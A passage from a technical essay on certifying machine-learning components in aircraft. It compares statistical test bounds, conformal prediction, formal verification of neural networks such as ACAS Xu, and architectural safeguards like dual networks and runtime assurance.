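p ≤ k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

The formula does not depend on the number of weights. The model was fixed before anyone drew the test images, so testing it on each image is like tossing the same biased coin, however complicated the model is. If the developers try *m* models on the test set and keep the best one, they have to replace ln(1/δ) with ln(m/δ), which makes the bound looser.

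With a million test images and δ = 10⁻⁶, the square root is 0.0026, so even a model that made no errors on those images would get an error-rate bound of about a quarter of one per cent. Hoeffding's inequality is this loose because it has to hold for every possible error rate, including 50 per cent, where the number of errors varies most from sample to sample.

A direct calculation does much better when the test produces no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than e^(−np). If *p* were greater than ln(1/δ)/n, this chance would be smaller than δ. So after a test without errors, with confidence of at least 1 − δ,

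p ≤ ln(1/δ) / n

For the same million images, ln(1/δ) is 13.8 and the bound is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, roughly 190 times lower than Hoeffding's. A single error would raise it to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. The number of images needed grows slowly with confidence. Reducing the chance of a wrong bound from 1 in 20 to 1 in a million takes only 4.6 times as many images for the same bound. The number grows much faster as the bound gets lower, since halving the bound at the same confidence takes twice as many images.

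People often hope to get a guarantee from the training data alone, without a large test set. The classical method uses the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which is the largest number of inputs that a type of model can label in every possible way by adjusting its weights. A straight line can separate three points on a page in every possible way as long as they are not in a row, but there is no set of four points for which it can do so. Its VC dimension is therefore three. For a yes-or-no classifier with VC dimension *d*, one standard version of the bound says that the error on new data exceeds the training error by at most

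√( (d(ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / n )

A bound on the gap between training error and true error has to cover every model that training could have produced, including those that memorise the training data, which deep networks have an enormous capacity to do. Each network in the part of Daedalean's system that measures the runway has about 2.25 million weights. If a classifier of that size had a VC dimension equal to its number of weights, which is low for a deep network, reducing the gap to one per cent would take about 300 billion training images. Bounding the error itself at one per cent, with δ = 10⁻⁶, would take only about 1,400 test images if the classifier made no errors on them.

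Balduzzi and colleagues say that such classical bounds are usually vacuous for deep networks, because they need too much data or allow an error larger than the maximum possible. Newer methods use properties of the trained network, such as how far it can be compressed, and give non-trivial results. But one of them guaranteed only a little over 5 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for a network that scored 65 per cent. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore recommend using test-based bounds for the guarantee and complexity measures to check for overfitting. They concede that a test-based bound proves that a network performs well on new data but doesn't explain why.

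Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, think a network can be certified without explaining why it produces its outputs. They treat it as a black box, as engineers do when they qualify hardware. They argue that network designs change too quickly for authorities to certify each type, and that allowing only interpretable models would give up safety improvements. Under their proposal, a separate quality team would keep a "certification set" of data that the developers never see. That set and the finished network would be enough to check performance, however the network was trained.

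Durand and colleagues' illustrative safety assessment allows a learned runway detector to miss the runway in one approach in 10,000. Showing this at 95 per cent confidence would take about 30,000 independent approaches without a miss, according to the zero-error formula. They propose to reduce the testing with a statistical method that concentrates simulated approaches where failures are likely and corrects for that selection. This works only if the simulated images resemble real ones closely enough, so Durand and colleagues want flight tests to validate the simulator.

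### From single images to flight hours

A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. A per-image bound of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ therefore allows up to about 0.5 bad images an hour, or one every two hours. If each bad image caused a major failure condition, that rate would be about 5,000 times the limit for a light single-engine aeroplane and 50,000 times the limit for a large one. Showing by testing alone that the system meets the light-aeroplane limit would require about five billion error-free images.

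An aeroplane cannot move far sideways in the tenth of a second that a bad image lasts, so conventional software can use the aircraft's recent motion to predict where the runway should appear next, and give little weight to an estimate that disagrees. Daedalean's runway tracker shows a runway for selection only after a minimum number of detections, and drops it after too many images without a detection. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements with a model of motion, then smooths the position estimates, giving less weight to those the network has marked as uncertain.

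Suppose a filter ensures that the guidance becomes dangerous only after three bad images in a row. If errors in successive images were independent, the chance of this at any given moment would be at most (1.4 × 10⁻⁵)³. This is equivalent to about 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, below even the limit for a catastrophic failure condition on an airliner. But if the glare that spoiled the first image also spoils the next two, the filter gives almost no protection. The case for statistical bounds at the stricter levels therefore depends on whether engineers may multiply these probabilities, which they cannot determine from the test-set mathematics.

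### An error region for each image

A filter also needs a measure of uncertainty for each estimate, which a bound on the overall error rate does not provide. A network can output its own uncertainty, but ordinary training does not ensure that this is accurate. Conformal prediction corrects for this using a calibration set of labelled images not used in training.

In a runway detector, for example, the network draws a box around the runway in each of 999 calibration images. For each image, engineers record the smallest margin, in pixels, that they would have to add to every side for the box to contain the whole runway. They sort the 999 margins and take the 950th smallest. In flight, the software enlarges every box by that margin. The next image's margin is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that the enlarged box contains the whole runway is at least 95 per cent.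 In general, with *n* calibration images and an accepted miss rate α, engineers take the margin ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The guarantee holds for any network, however its errors are distributed, although a poor network gets large boxes. The calibration images and the new image must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent samples from one distribution always meet this condition.

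The 95 per cent is also an average over all conditions and over possible calibration sets. If a tenth of approaches are hazy, the boxes could cover the runway 97 per cent of the time in clear air but only 77 per cent in haze and still meet the guarantee. The method also needs a lot of data when α is small. At α = 10⁻⁶, it cannot set a finite margin with fewer than 999,999 calibration images, so the guarantee holds only if the box covers the entire image.

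Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, applied conformal prediction to two widely used object detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, after training them further on aerial images. Users choose the acceptable risk, and the method enlarges the detected box to match. The usual score for object detectors is based on overlap between the predicted box and the true one, so a box can score well while cutting off the end of the runway. Zouzou and colleagues therefore introduced C-mAP, a version of the score that fits the conformal guarantee. They conclude that the method makes runway detection more reliable and helps prepare for certification. At the miss rates people normally choose for conformal prediction, such as 5 or 10 per cent, the boxes are useful as input to a filter, but those rates are far above a certification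 limit.

Conformal prediction can also help decide when to ignore the network. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) groups it with other methods that estimate uncertainty and discard outputs that are too uncertain. Its landing experiment covers distances from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles, positions up to 4 degrees either side of the runway's centreline, and roll and yaw of up to 10 degrees. But if software discards images with large error regions, the original guarantee no longer applies to the images it keeps, because that guarantee was an average over the kept and discarded images together.

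*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a network that locates points on the runway, with sub-pixel precision on a dataset of runway images, and outputs an uncertainty for each. The system then adapts a check from satellite navigation called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which detects inconsistent measurements. Four runway corners, for example, give eight image coordinates, but the aircraft's position and orientation involve only six unknowns. If no combination of position and orientation fits all eight coordinates within their uncertainties, the software can reject the output. This would catch one misplaced corner, but it might miss four corners placed on a parallel taxiway, because their coordinates could still be consistent with each other.

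### The FAA–Daedalean landing study

The study by Balduzzi and colleagues, which ran from September 2020 to September 2021, shows how much of the statistical case one company could assemble in a year. The system uses a single 12-megapixel camera. One network finds the runway, and an ensemble of four others measures its geometry in a small crop of the image. The four have the same design but started training from different random weights, and the system treats differences between their outputs as a sign of uncertainty. Conventional software takes the runway's width from a database, calculates the aircraft's position and filters the result.

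The required level of rigour depended on how the guidance was used. If a pilot only consults it in clear daytime weather, wrong guidance without a warning would be a major failure condition, and the team assigned level C. In an autonomous aircraft, the same error could cause a crash into the ground, so the guidance would need level A.

On 31 March 2021, with FAA staff watching, the team flew eighteen approaches at airports in Florida. The system mostly performed well, including on one runway that was not in its training data. On another runway missing from that data, it gave no guidance in two of four approaches because a parallel runway came into view first, but it detected that its uncertainty was too high. It briefly lost the runway during sharp manoeuvres because the onboard computer could run the detector only every 1.4 seconds. Between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges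 as a runway. In one approach, it underestimated distance and height because the runway width in the database was slightly wrong, an error that testing the network alone would not have revealed.

Eighteen approaches are far too few for a useful bound, and the detector for unfamiliar inputs was switched off because it was unfinished. The recorded images provide more evidence, since Daedalean had over 200,000 labelled real images from 14 airports, plus 30,000 synthetic ones. To work out its position, the system uses the distance in the image from the runway's near end to the point where the runway's edges would meet. The table gives the errors in that distance at one stage of training. If the network's stated uncertainty were right, about 68 per cent of errors would fall within it.

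| Validation images | Median error, pixels | Error that 5% of images exceed, pixels | Errors within stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random frames from the training approaches | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
| Separate approaches, Buochs, Switzerland | 1.1 | 31.9 | 80% |
| Separate approaches, Florida | 1.8 | 12.9 | 63% |
| Separate approaches, Brno, Czech Republic | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
| Runways absent from training | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

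On runways absent from training, the median error was about ten times as large as on random frames from familiar approaches, and the network was badly overconfident. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that it had memorised some features of the training runways and needed more varied data or a simpler design. The table also shows why the choice of test set matters. A random frame may have been recorded a fraction of a second before or after a training image, so a test on such frames could produce an excellent bound that does not apply to a new airport.

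The data also had gaps. The team divided the range of aircraft positions into 1,000 cells, and about 300 contained no images. Most of the empty cells covered situations that are dangerous to fly. The team also wanted more images of bad weather, desert surroundings and runways wider than 50 metres.

They did not collect a test set, because the system was still being designed and a suitable one would have cost too much. To demonstrate the calculation, they used validation results and supposed that a million test images had given the same averages. They also assumed that the errors, divided by the network's stated uncertainty, follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation below 5. Under these assumptions, the chance that any of the six averages or six standard deviations lies outside its calculated range is one in ten million. For example, the average error in the horizontal position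 of the point where the runway's edges meet would be between 0.255 and 0.313 times the stated uncertainty.

That calculation bounds the average and spread of the errors, but it gives little information about rare large errors unless the normal distribution holds far from the average. The plotted errors depart from that distribution mainly at the extremes, where the dangerous ones are. The calculation also excludes one runway whose errors were clearly biased. The result demonstrates a method but cannot serve as a bound for the test aircraft.

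Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that collecting a million real images would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view, and that labelling them would take twenty people about six weeks. An avionics company could afford this, and Daedalean had applied for approval of its traffic detector by the end of 2021. But at six images a second and about 90 seconds an approach, a million images come from only about 1,850 approaches. If each approach counted as one independent trial, a test with no failures would bound the failure rate at 0.75 per cent of approaches at δ = 10⁻⁶. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) looks at the most demanding design assurance level.

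## The case for mathematical proof

A test only samples a network's behaviour, so even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty about the true error rate. Supporters of formal verification think engineers can remove part of this uncertainty. Engineers write a requirement as a formula about the network's inputs and outputs, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that the formula holds for every input in a stated set. A successful proof holds regardless of how often the aircraft meets each input, so engineers don't need a representative sample of flight conditions. If the requirement is false, the verifier can often produce an input that breaks it, which helps a designer more than an error rate does.

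### A proof by hand

Most verifiers handle networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU is a neuron that passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero, so it is either on or off. Once someone fixes which neurons are on, the network becomes a linear formula, which is easy to analyse.

Consider an invented network with one input, x, which can be anything from −1 to 2, and two neurons:

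h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(x − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

The output y must never exceed 1.2. Testing individual values of x cannot prove this, because there are always more values between them.

The verifier starts with bound propagation, which calculates the range of each neuron's output from the range of its inputs. Since x lies between −1 and 2, h₁ lies between 0 and 2. The input to the second neuron lies between −2 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. This gives an upper bound on y of 2 − 2 × 0 = 2. The bound is correct but too loose, because it combines h₁ = 2, which occurs only when x = 2, with h₂ = 0, which occurs only when x is 1 or less.

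Better verifiers keep track of x by bounding each neuron with a straight line. On this range, h₁ is never above 2(x + 1)/3 and h₂ is never below (x − 1)/3. Therefore

y ≤ 2(x + 1)/3 − 2(x − 1)/3 = 4/3

This is closer, but still above 1.2, so the verifier turns to case splitting and treats the second neuron's two states separately:

- Off: x is at most 1 and h₂ = 0, so y = h₁, which is at most 1.
- On: x is at least 1, so the first neuron must be on too. Then y = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x, which is also at most 1.

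In both cases, y stays below 1.2, which proves the requirement for every x in the range. If the limit had been 0.9, the same calculation would have given a counterexample, x = 1, where y = 1.

With *n* neurons there can be 2ⁿ cases, which for 300 neurons is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. In practice, a verifier can skip most of the cases. In the example, switching the second neuron on also settled the first. Similarly, on real networks, Katz and colleagues often needed to split on only about a tenth of the neurons before tighter bounds settled the rest.

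### The collision-avoidance networks

The networks they studied came from ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had calculated the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. That size was a concern for certified avionics hardware, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its relative heading and the two speeds. It scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network runs.

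Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient to rule out faulty behaviour between the tested points. They used their verifier, Reluplex, to check ten properties. For 42 networks, they proved that the advisory is never "clear of conflict" in two kinds of situation where the intruder is directly ahead. For one network, they also proved that it advises a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left.

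Other properties failed. In 35 networks, "clear of conflict" could get the worst score even though the intruder was far away and much slower. The developers accepted this because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their last advisory, so only the property needed correcting. One network gave an advisory inconsistent with the original table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining. The verifier ran out of time before settling some questions, and one property took about 110 hours of computing.

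Each of these properties concerns a single run of a single network. But ACAS Xu runs once a second, and what matters is whether the aircraft collide after a whole series of advisories. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks and the aircraft's motion together, working backwards from collisions:

1. They divided all possible collisions, defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally at the same altitude, into about 1.27 million small groups by position, speed, heading and previous advisory.
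2. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. They rounded those earlier situations to a grid and ran the networks at each grid point, keeping only the points where the networks would really have given the advisory that led to the collision.
4. They repeated this until no situations were left, which would prove the group unreachable, or until they got back to an encounter that began outside the system's range of ten nautical miles.

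Bak and Tran made the system's task easy by assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. The search still usually found a path to a collision in less than a minute, and when they replayed such cases without the rounding, the aircraft still collided. In one case, a slow aircraft got its first turn advisory as soon as the intruder came into range, but it was already too late to avoid a collision. In another, more worrying case, a fast intruder was coming from behind, and the networks turned the slower aircraft back into its path when it was already moving out of the way.

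Bak and Tran proved safety for a limited case, when the aircraft carrying the system flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, or roughly 590 to 710 knots. The proof took 3.7 million checks and 32 minutes. It applies only to a version that rounds its inputs to the grid in flight, which makes it behave like a large lookup table again. They found a collision at a slightly lower speed, 964 feet per second.

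These collisions do not contradict the 2017 proofs. A network can satisfy "always turn when the intruder is directly ahead" and still turn too late, or give a different advisory ten seconds later that undoes the first. In one of the collisions, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before impact, just as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to +180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump in the input caused the collision, which checking a single run of the network would not reveal. A proof about a component therefore may not carry over to the closed loop, where the component's outputs change its later inputs. The closed-loop analysis is also limited because it checks for collisions only once a second and uses an idealised model of how aircraft turn.

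Random simulation would have found some of these failures, though not the most extreme ones. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude and got about 17 collisions per batch, or one in 88,000. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, the rate was about one in 21 million. In 150 million same-altitude simulations, the system's own aircraft never flew faster than 452 feet per second in a collision, whereas the backward search found a case at 882. A supporter of statistical bounds could reply that rates this low may be tolerable, but that depends on how often such encounters happen in real traffic. The proof method was supposed to make that frequency irrelevant, and it does so only when the proof succeeds. If a counterexample can't be removed, someone has to estimate how often it would occur.

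### Proof in a certification project

EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace examined where proofs could fit into certification in a joint project, Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA), which reported in April 2023. Their test case was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical bearing on an aircraft, for maintenance staff on the ground. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, formal methods can provide evidence on a model's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour, for some of the key objectives in EASA's draft guidance. Engineers would otherwise have to test for these properties. The project combined formal methods with statistics to address data quality. It did not recommend any specific tool.

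*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a talk by a Collins engineer, defines stability as how a network responds to small disturbances around its training examples, and robustness as how it responds near the edge of its operational design domain (ODD). Verification researchers mostly use "local robustness" for what Cofer calls stability, so a proof of robustness can establish less than an aviation engineer would assume.

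Collins also gave researchers its bearing networks as a public benchmark, which shows what the properties look like. The input is a series of sensor readings totalling 400 to 800 numbers. One type of property limits how much the estimate may change when 2 to 16 of these numbers shift by 5 to 40 per cent. Others require the estimate to respond sensibly when readings move steadily in one direction, or to stay within an expected range when the inputs are within given ranges.

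The stability requirement is meant to hold for every possible bearing. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) replaces such general properties with local ones, each covering a neighbourhood of one example in the test data. It leaves justifying this step and bounding the approximation to future work. So although each local result is certain, the conclusion about all bearings still depends on whether the test examples are representative, as it does in the statistical approach. A later Collins talk, Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, presented a way to bound the error on new data by proof, without a confidence level. If that works at useful sizes, it would close this gap for simple inputs.

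Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, from Imperial College London and Boeing, also analysed two Boeing systems that use neural networks and obtained either conditions for safe operation or counterexamples. Cofer describes a similar analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The network always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but failed to turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance.

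### Scale and speed in 2026

Verifiers have become much faster since Reluplex. Researchers compare them in a yearly competition, which eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The next round included thirteen tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The table shows how many questions the best tool could settle, by proof or counterexample.

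| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Questions | Settled by best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Collins bearing life | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 100% |
| Image generators, each joined to a network that judges the image | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 | 95% |
| Classifiers of small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |

The ACAS Xu questions cover the ten properties from 2017. Three tools answered all 186 questions within the limit of 116 seconds each, and found that the property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. Seven tools answered every question about the bearing networks and found that 17 of the 62 properties fail.

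The photograph classifiers are about as large as each network that measures the runway in Daedalean's landing system, so the number of weights alone no longer rules out a proof about such a network. The number of inputs seems to matter at least as much. Proposers also choose hard questions, and for the photographs they removed those that a simple method could prove. The best tool settled 63 per cent of a set of 60 questions selected for difficulty.

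The answers are also not perfectly reliable. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer in the main track that the organisers counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, including the winner, which gave one. This is partly because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while computers round them, so a result very close to the limit can change with the order of the additions. Katz and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that rounding prevented Reluplex from guaranteeing its results. For the strictest assurance levels, an authority would presumably want a proof that a second, simpler program can check. The organisers name such proofs as a long-term goal. In the meantime, agreement between independent tools helps, and new tools are getting easier to write. An AI coding assistant did most of the work on the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months, and the organisers penalised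 none of its answers in the main track.

### A network in place of the camera

These successes mostly concern networks with simple inputs. A controller that uses camera images to steer an aircraft along a taxiway is harder to analyse, because the next image depends on where the aircraft moves, and nobody has an equation that turns a position into an image. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, say there is no established way to model mathematically the wide range of images such a system might encounter.

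In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with a second network, trained to generate the image the camera would see from a given position and heading. They joined this network to the controller. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the rest of the scene. That is few enough for the methods that work on ACAS Xu. They proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway from a large region of starting positions. Their proof covers the closed loop, so it avoids the weakness of the early ACAS Xu proofs.

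The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. Two numbers cannot represent every combination of shadow, standing water, tyre marks and parked vehicles. If the generator never produces a puddle, the proof does not cover an aircraft taxiing past one. Sydney Katz and colleagues used a measure called recall to compare how well different generators cover real images, but recall has to be estimated from a sample of those images. The uncertainty has moved from the controller to the generator, and engineers would again need a statistical bound, this time on how often the camera captures an image that the generator cannot produce.

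### No formula for a runway

For ACAS Xu, "the intruder is directly ahead" can be written as a range of angles, but no one can write "this image contains a runway" as a condition on pixel values. Such a formula would itself be a runway detector, so there would be little need to train one. Checking the network on every possible combination of pixel values does not help either. Cheng, Huang and colleagues note in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* that the verifier then always finds counterexamples, but experts reject them because the images lack texture or are otherwise too unlike anything a camera records.

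Researchers therefore prove a property they can define precisely, usually local robustness. A network is locally robust at a test image x if, for a chosen small number δ, it gives the same label to x and to every image whose pixel values each differ from those of x by at most δ. This property is also popular outside image recognition. For example, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) verified it for networks that detect faults in satellites.

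The airport-sign reader takes 49,152 input numbers. Even if each number can move by only one brightness step up or down, the number of possible images has more than 23,000 digits. A proof can cover all of these images, which no test campaign could, but a person would see them all as the same picture. Two photographs of a runway taken a second apart usually differ by much more, so a proof for the first does not extend to the second. One set of questions in the 2026 competition covers camera movements instead of pixel changes, and the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

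A network can also be locally robust but wrong. It may mistake a taxiway for a runway and keep making that mistake when the image changes slightly. Researchers can exclude such errors by counting only the test images that the network labels correctly and for which they can prove robustness. One classifier of small photographs in the competition, trained to make proofs easier, labels 84 per cent of its test images correctly. For 66 per cent of all the test images, the label is correct and a verifier could also prove that shifts of up to 2 brightness steps out of 255 leave it unchanged. Both figures are shares of a test set, so applying them to the next image in flight requires the same sampling assumptions as before.

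Cheng and colleagues tried to learn the missing formula from examples. They worked with an Audi network that uses images of the road to suggest where the car should go next. People marked which images showed a particular feature, such as a road bending right, and the researchers trained a small second network to recognise that feature from the values in the Audi network's last layers. The verifier then had to show only that no combination of those values makes the second network report a right bend while the first suggests steering far left. They proved this for values within the range seen in training, so a monitor would have to check that the values stay in that range while driving. They could not prove the more useful property that the network never suggests going straight on in a right-hand bend. For features such as traffic in the next lane, the second network did little better than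 chance, probably because the last layers no longer contained that information.

The second network can also be wrong. If γ is the probability that an image shows a right bend and the second network misses it, the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ. Engineers have to estimate γ from labelled images, so they still need a test set as well as the proof.

Cofer proposes starting with networks for which the specification problem doesn't arise. Cofer thinks a small network with a few well-defined numerical inputs, "i.e., not images", could support functions up to DAL A. Proofs would help show that training introduced no unintended behaviour, and for some of these networks engineers could also test the whole range of inputs at high resolution. Cofer accepts that complex networks cannot yet meet such objectives, and that perception, a strength of machine learning, is also the hardest thing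 to verify.

This is a reasonable plan for networks like those of ACAS Xu, and the speed of current verifiers supports it. But Cofer also says that machine learning is unnecessary for such simple functions, because alternatives exist and the network only saves memory or computing time. Aircraft makers mainly want learned components to process camera images. For those components, a proof can rule out some kinds of error but cannot show that the network has found the runway.

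## The case for limiting what the learned component can do

Engines sometimes fail, so airliners have at least two. Some engineers want to treat learned components the same way. They accept that a network will make mistakes and design the rest of the aircraft so that the mistakes do little harm, rather than trying to show that the network is nearly always right. They can give the network a job in which errors hardly matter, require its output to agree with a second network's, or have conventional software monitor it and take over when necessary.

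### A job in which errors hardly matter

The airport-sign reader needs only level D when it just reads signs aloud to the pilot. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021) checked each objective in the existing standards and concluded that a frozen network can meet all those that apply at this level. Their argument depends on treating training as part of system design, completed before software development begins. Programmers then write code that carries out the finished network's arithmetic. Any conventional software around the network goes through DO-178C as usual.

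This division lets developers classify the finished network as low-level requirements, the requirements from which a programmer writes code. The high-level requirements are ordinary sentences that people write and review, stating, for example, which signs the system must read and from how far away. Dmitriev and colleagues took the idea from model-based development, in which engineers design a function as an executable model and then turn the model into code. DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C on that method, already allows such a model to serve as low-level requirements.

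DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements at level D, so developers don't have to explain the weights or trace them to anything. They still have to write the high-level requirements, test the program against them in normal and abnormal conditions, check that it works on the flight computer, and control every version of the code and data.

DO-178C also has a category for parameter data files, which change a program's behaviour without changing its code. A file of network weights seems to fit, but Dmitriev and colleagues don't use the category because developers would have to verify all the behaviour the file produces, which is impossible for a large network. The network passes partly because of the label on its weights, but level D is just as lenient towards conventional software. A program can fly at this level without anyone reviewing its detailed design, because a failure would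 have only minor effects. The network's accuracy at this level therefore depends entirely on how demanding the written requirements and tests are.

In *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025), Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues tried to automate part of the level D work. Their case study, Air Sight, detects and identifies military and civilian vehicles for the crew of a reconnaissance aircraft. Software checked its accuracy, its response to blur and noise, and shifts in the data, while people reviewed documents and usability. The team turned the results into scores out of 100 and took a weighted average.

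| Process | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 78.2 | 0.30 |
| Verification and validation | 90.0 | 0.35 |
| Quality assurance | 52.5 | 0.20 |
| Configuration management | 61.5 | 0.15 |
| Weighted total | 74.7 | |

A total between 70 and 80 counts as "Moderate Assurance" on their scale, and they concluded that Air Sight meets the criteria for level D. But the quality-assurance score alone would count as "Insufficient Assurance". Operators had trouble interpreting the detector's decisions in complex, fast-changing scenes, and audits scored only 50. Because the total is an average, good test results can make up for poor audits, whereas under DO-178C an applicant is expected to satisfy each applicable objective. The total also depends on the weights, and swapping those for verification and quality assurance would lower it to 69, or "Limited Assurance". Air Sight's two lowest scores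 were for processes that, according to Dmitriev and colleagues, machine learning leaves largely unchanged, so better conventional practice could raise those scores.

These are the team's own scores, and an authority would still have to accept the method. With artificial noise added to the images, the detector found 75 per cent of the vehicles, which Sridhar and colleagues considered acceptable for level D. A DAL reflects danger to the aircraft and the people aboard, so a detector that misses a quarter of the vehicles on the ground can still belong at level D, even if its output influences tactical decisions.

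### Two networks that have to agree

The sign reader needs level C if it also warns the crew and brakes at a "do not enter" sign. For this version, *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) adds a second network and a conventional program that compares their outputs. The team made the two networks as different as it could. One, written in MATLAB and trained on images from the FlightGear simulator, is YOLOv2, which finds objects in a single pass. The other, written in Python and trained on images from the X-Plane simulator, is Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain a sign and then classifies them. Different people developed the two networks, and the requirements also call for different hardware and testers.

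The comparing program passes on the first network's answer only if both networks report the same type of sign in roughly the same place. It checks the place by dividing the area where the two boxes overlap by the total area they cover. On the test images, this ratio averaged 0.66. Dmitriev and colleagues set the minimum at 0.32, which is loose enough that two boxes of equal size can be offset by half their width and still pass.

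The safety argument is that a wrong sign reaches the crew only if both networks make matching mistakes. On this basis, Dmitriev and colleagues assign level D to each network and level C to the whole system. Of the 23 further objectives that apply at level C, they met 14 directly and four by testing the network model instead of the final executable code. For the other five, which include tracing the low-level requirements and measuring structural coverage, they relied on the architecture, so the second network substitutes for an understanding of the first.

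If each network misreads one sign in 100 and the errors are independent, both misread the same sign once in 10,000. If the same conditions cause both to fail, the rate could be as high as one in 100. Different designs and training images make independence more plausible, but both networks receive images from the aircraft's forward-facing camera, and the data requirements name the same three American airports for both. The joint error rate therefore has to be measured, and Dmitriev and colleagues don't report one. They report that the second network reached 100 per cent average precision on its simulated test images. They chose the 0.32 threshold to keep the system available more than 95 per cent of the time, which does not limit the rate of dangerous errors. Their data records list 552 images. Even if the networks had made no matching mistakes on 552 independent images, the zero-error formula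 would bound the joint error rate only at about half a per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

Requiring agreement can also make a warning system miss more of the hazards it is meant to detect. Suppose each network independently misses one "do not enter" sign in 100. At least one network then misses about one sign in 50, and when only one misses it, the comparison marks the output as invalid. If the brakes respond only to valid output, the aircraft will pass about twice as many of these signs without braking as it would with a single network. The designers could have the system warn the crew whenever the networks disagree, but that would produce more false warnings and would not help when both networks miss the sign.

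### A monitor, a switch and a fallback

Runtime assurance uses conventional software as the safeguard instead of a second network. ASTM F3269 is the industry standard for the method. Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, compared its 2021 edition with recommendations from NASA research. The design has five parts:

1. An input manager checks the sensor data that the monitor will use.
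2. The learned component calculates its output.
3. A monitor checks whether that output, or the aircraft's present course, is about to break a safety limit.
4. A switch passes on either the learned component's output or the fallback's, but never both.
5. The fallback keeps the aircraft safe, perhaps with fewer capabilities.

Some military jets already have a system of this kind for pilots. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System warns a pilot who is about to hit the ground and flies the recovery manoeuvre if the pilot does not react.

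*Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020) sets out how to assign DALs to these parts. The monitor, the switch and the fallback all get the level that the worst failure of the function requires. The learned component gets a lower level, or none. Peterson and colleagues call the fallback the primary system, even if it almost never runs, because the safety case relies on it. They compare it to mechanical brakes that back up an electronic system and meet the certification requirements, even though the electronic brakes do most of the braking. In effect, the authority would be certifying the aircraft's ability to safely stop using the learned component.

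The method reduces assurance work only slightly at first. Peterson and colleagues applied it to automatic landing for a notional electric air taxi and counted 848 software assurance activities, compared with 880 under the usual process, a reduction of less than 4 per cent. They expect a larger benefit when the company updates the advanced software, because it would not need to verify the monitor again. In one scenario, the number of activities fell by up to a factor of seven. They also found that defining the monitor's limits would take substantial effort, and recommended a separate study to measure it.

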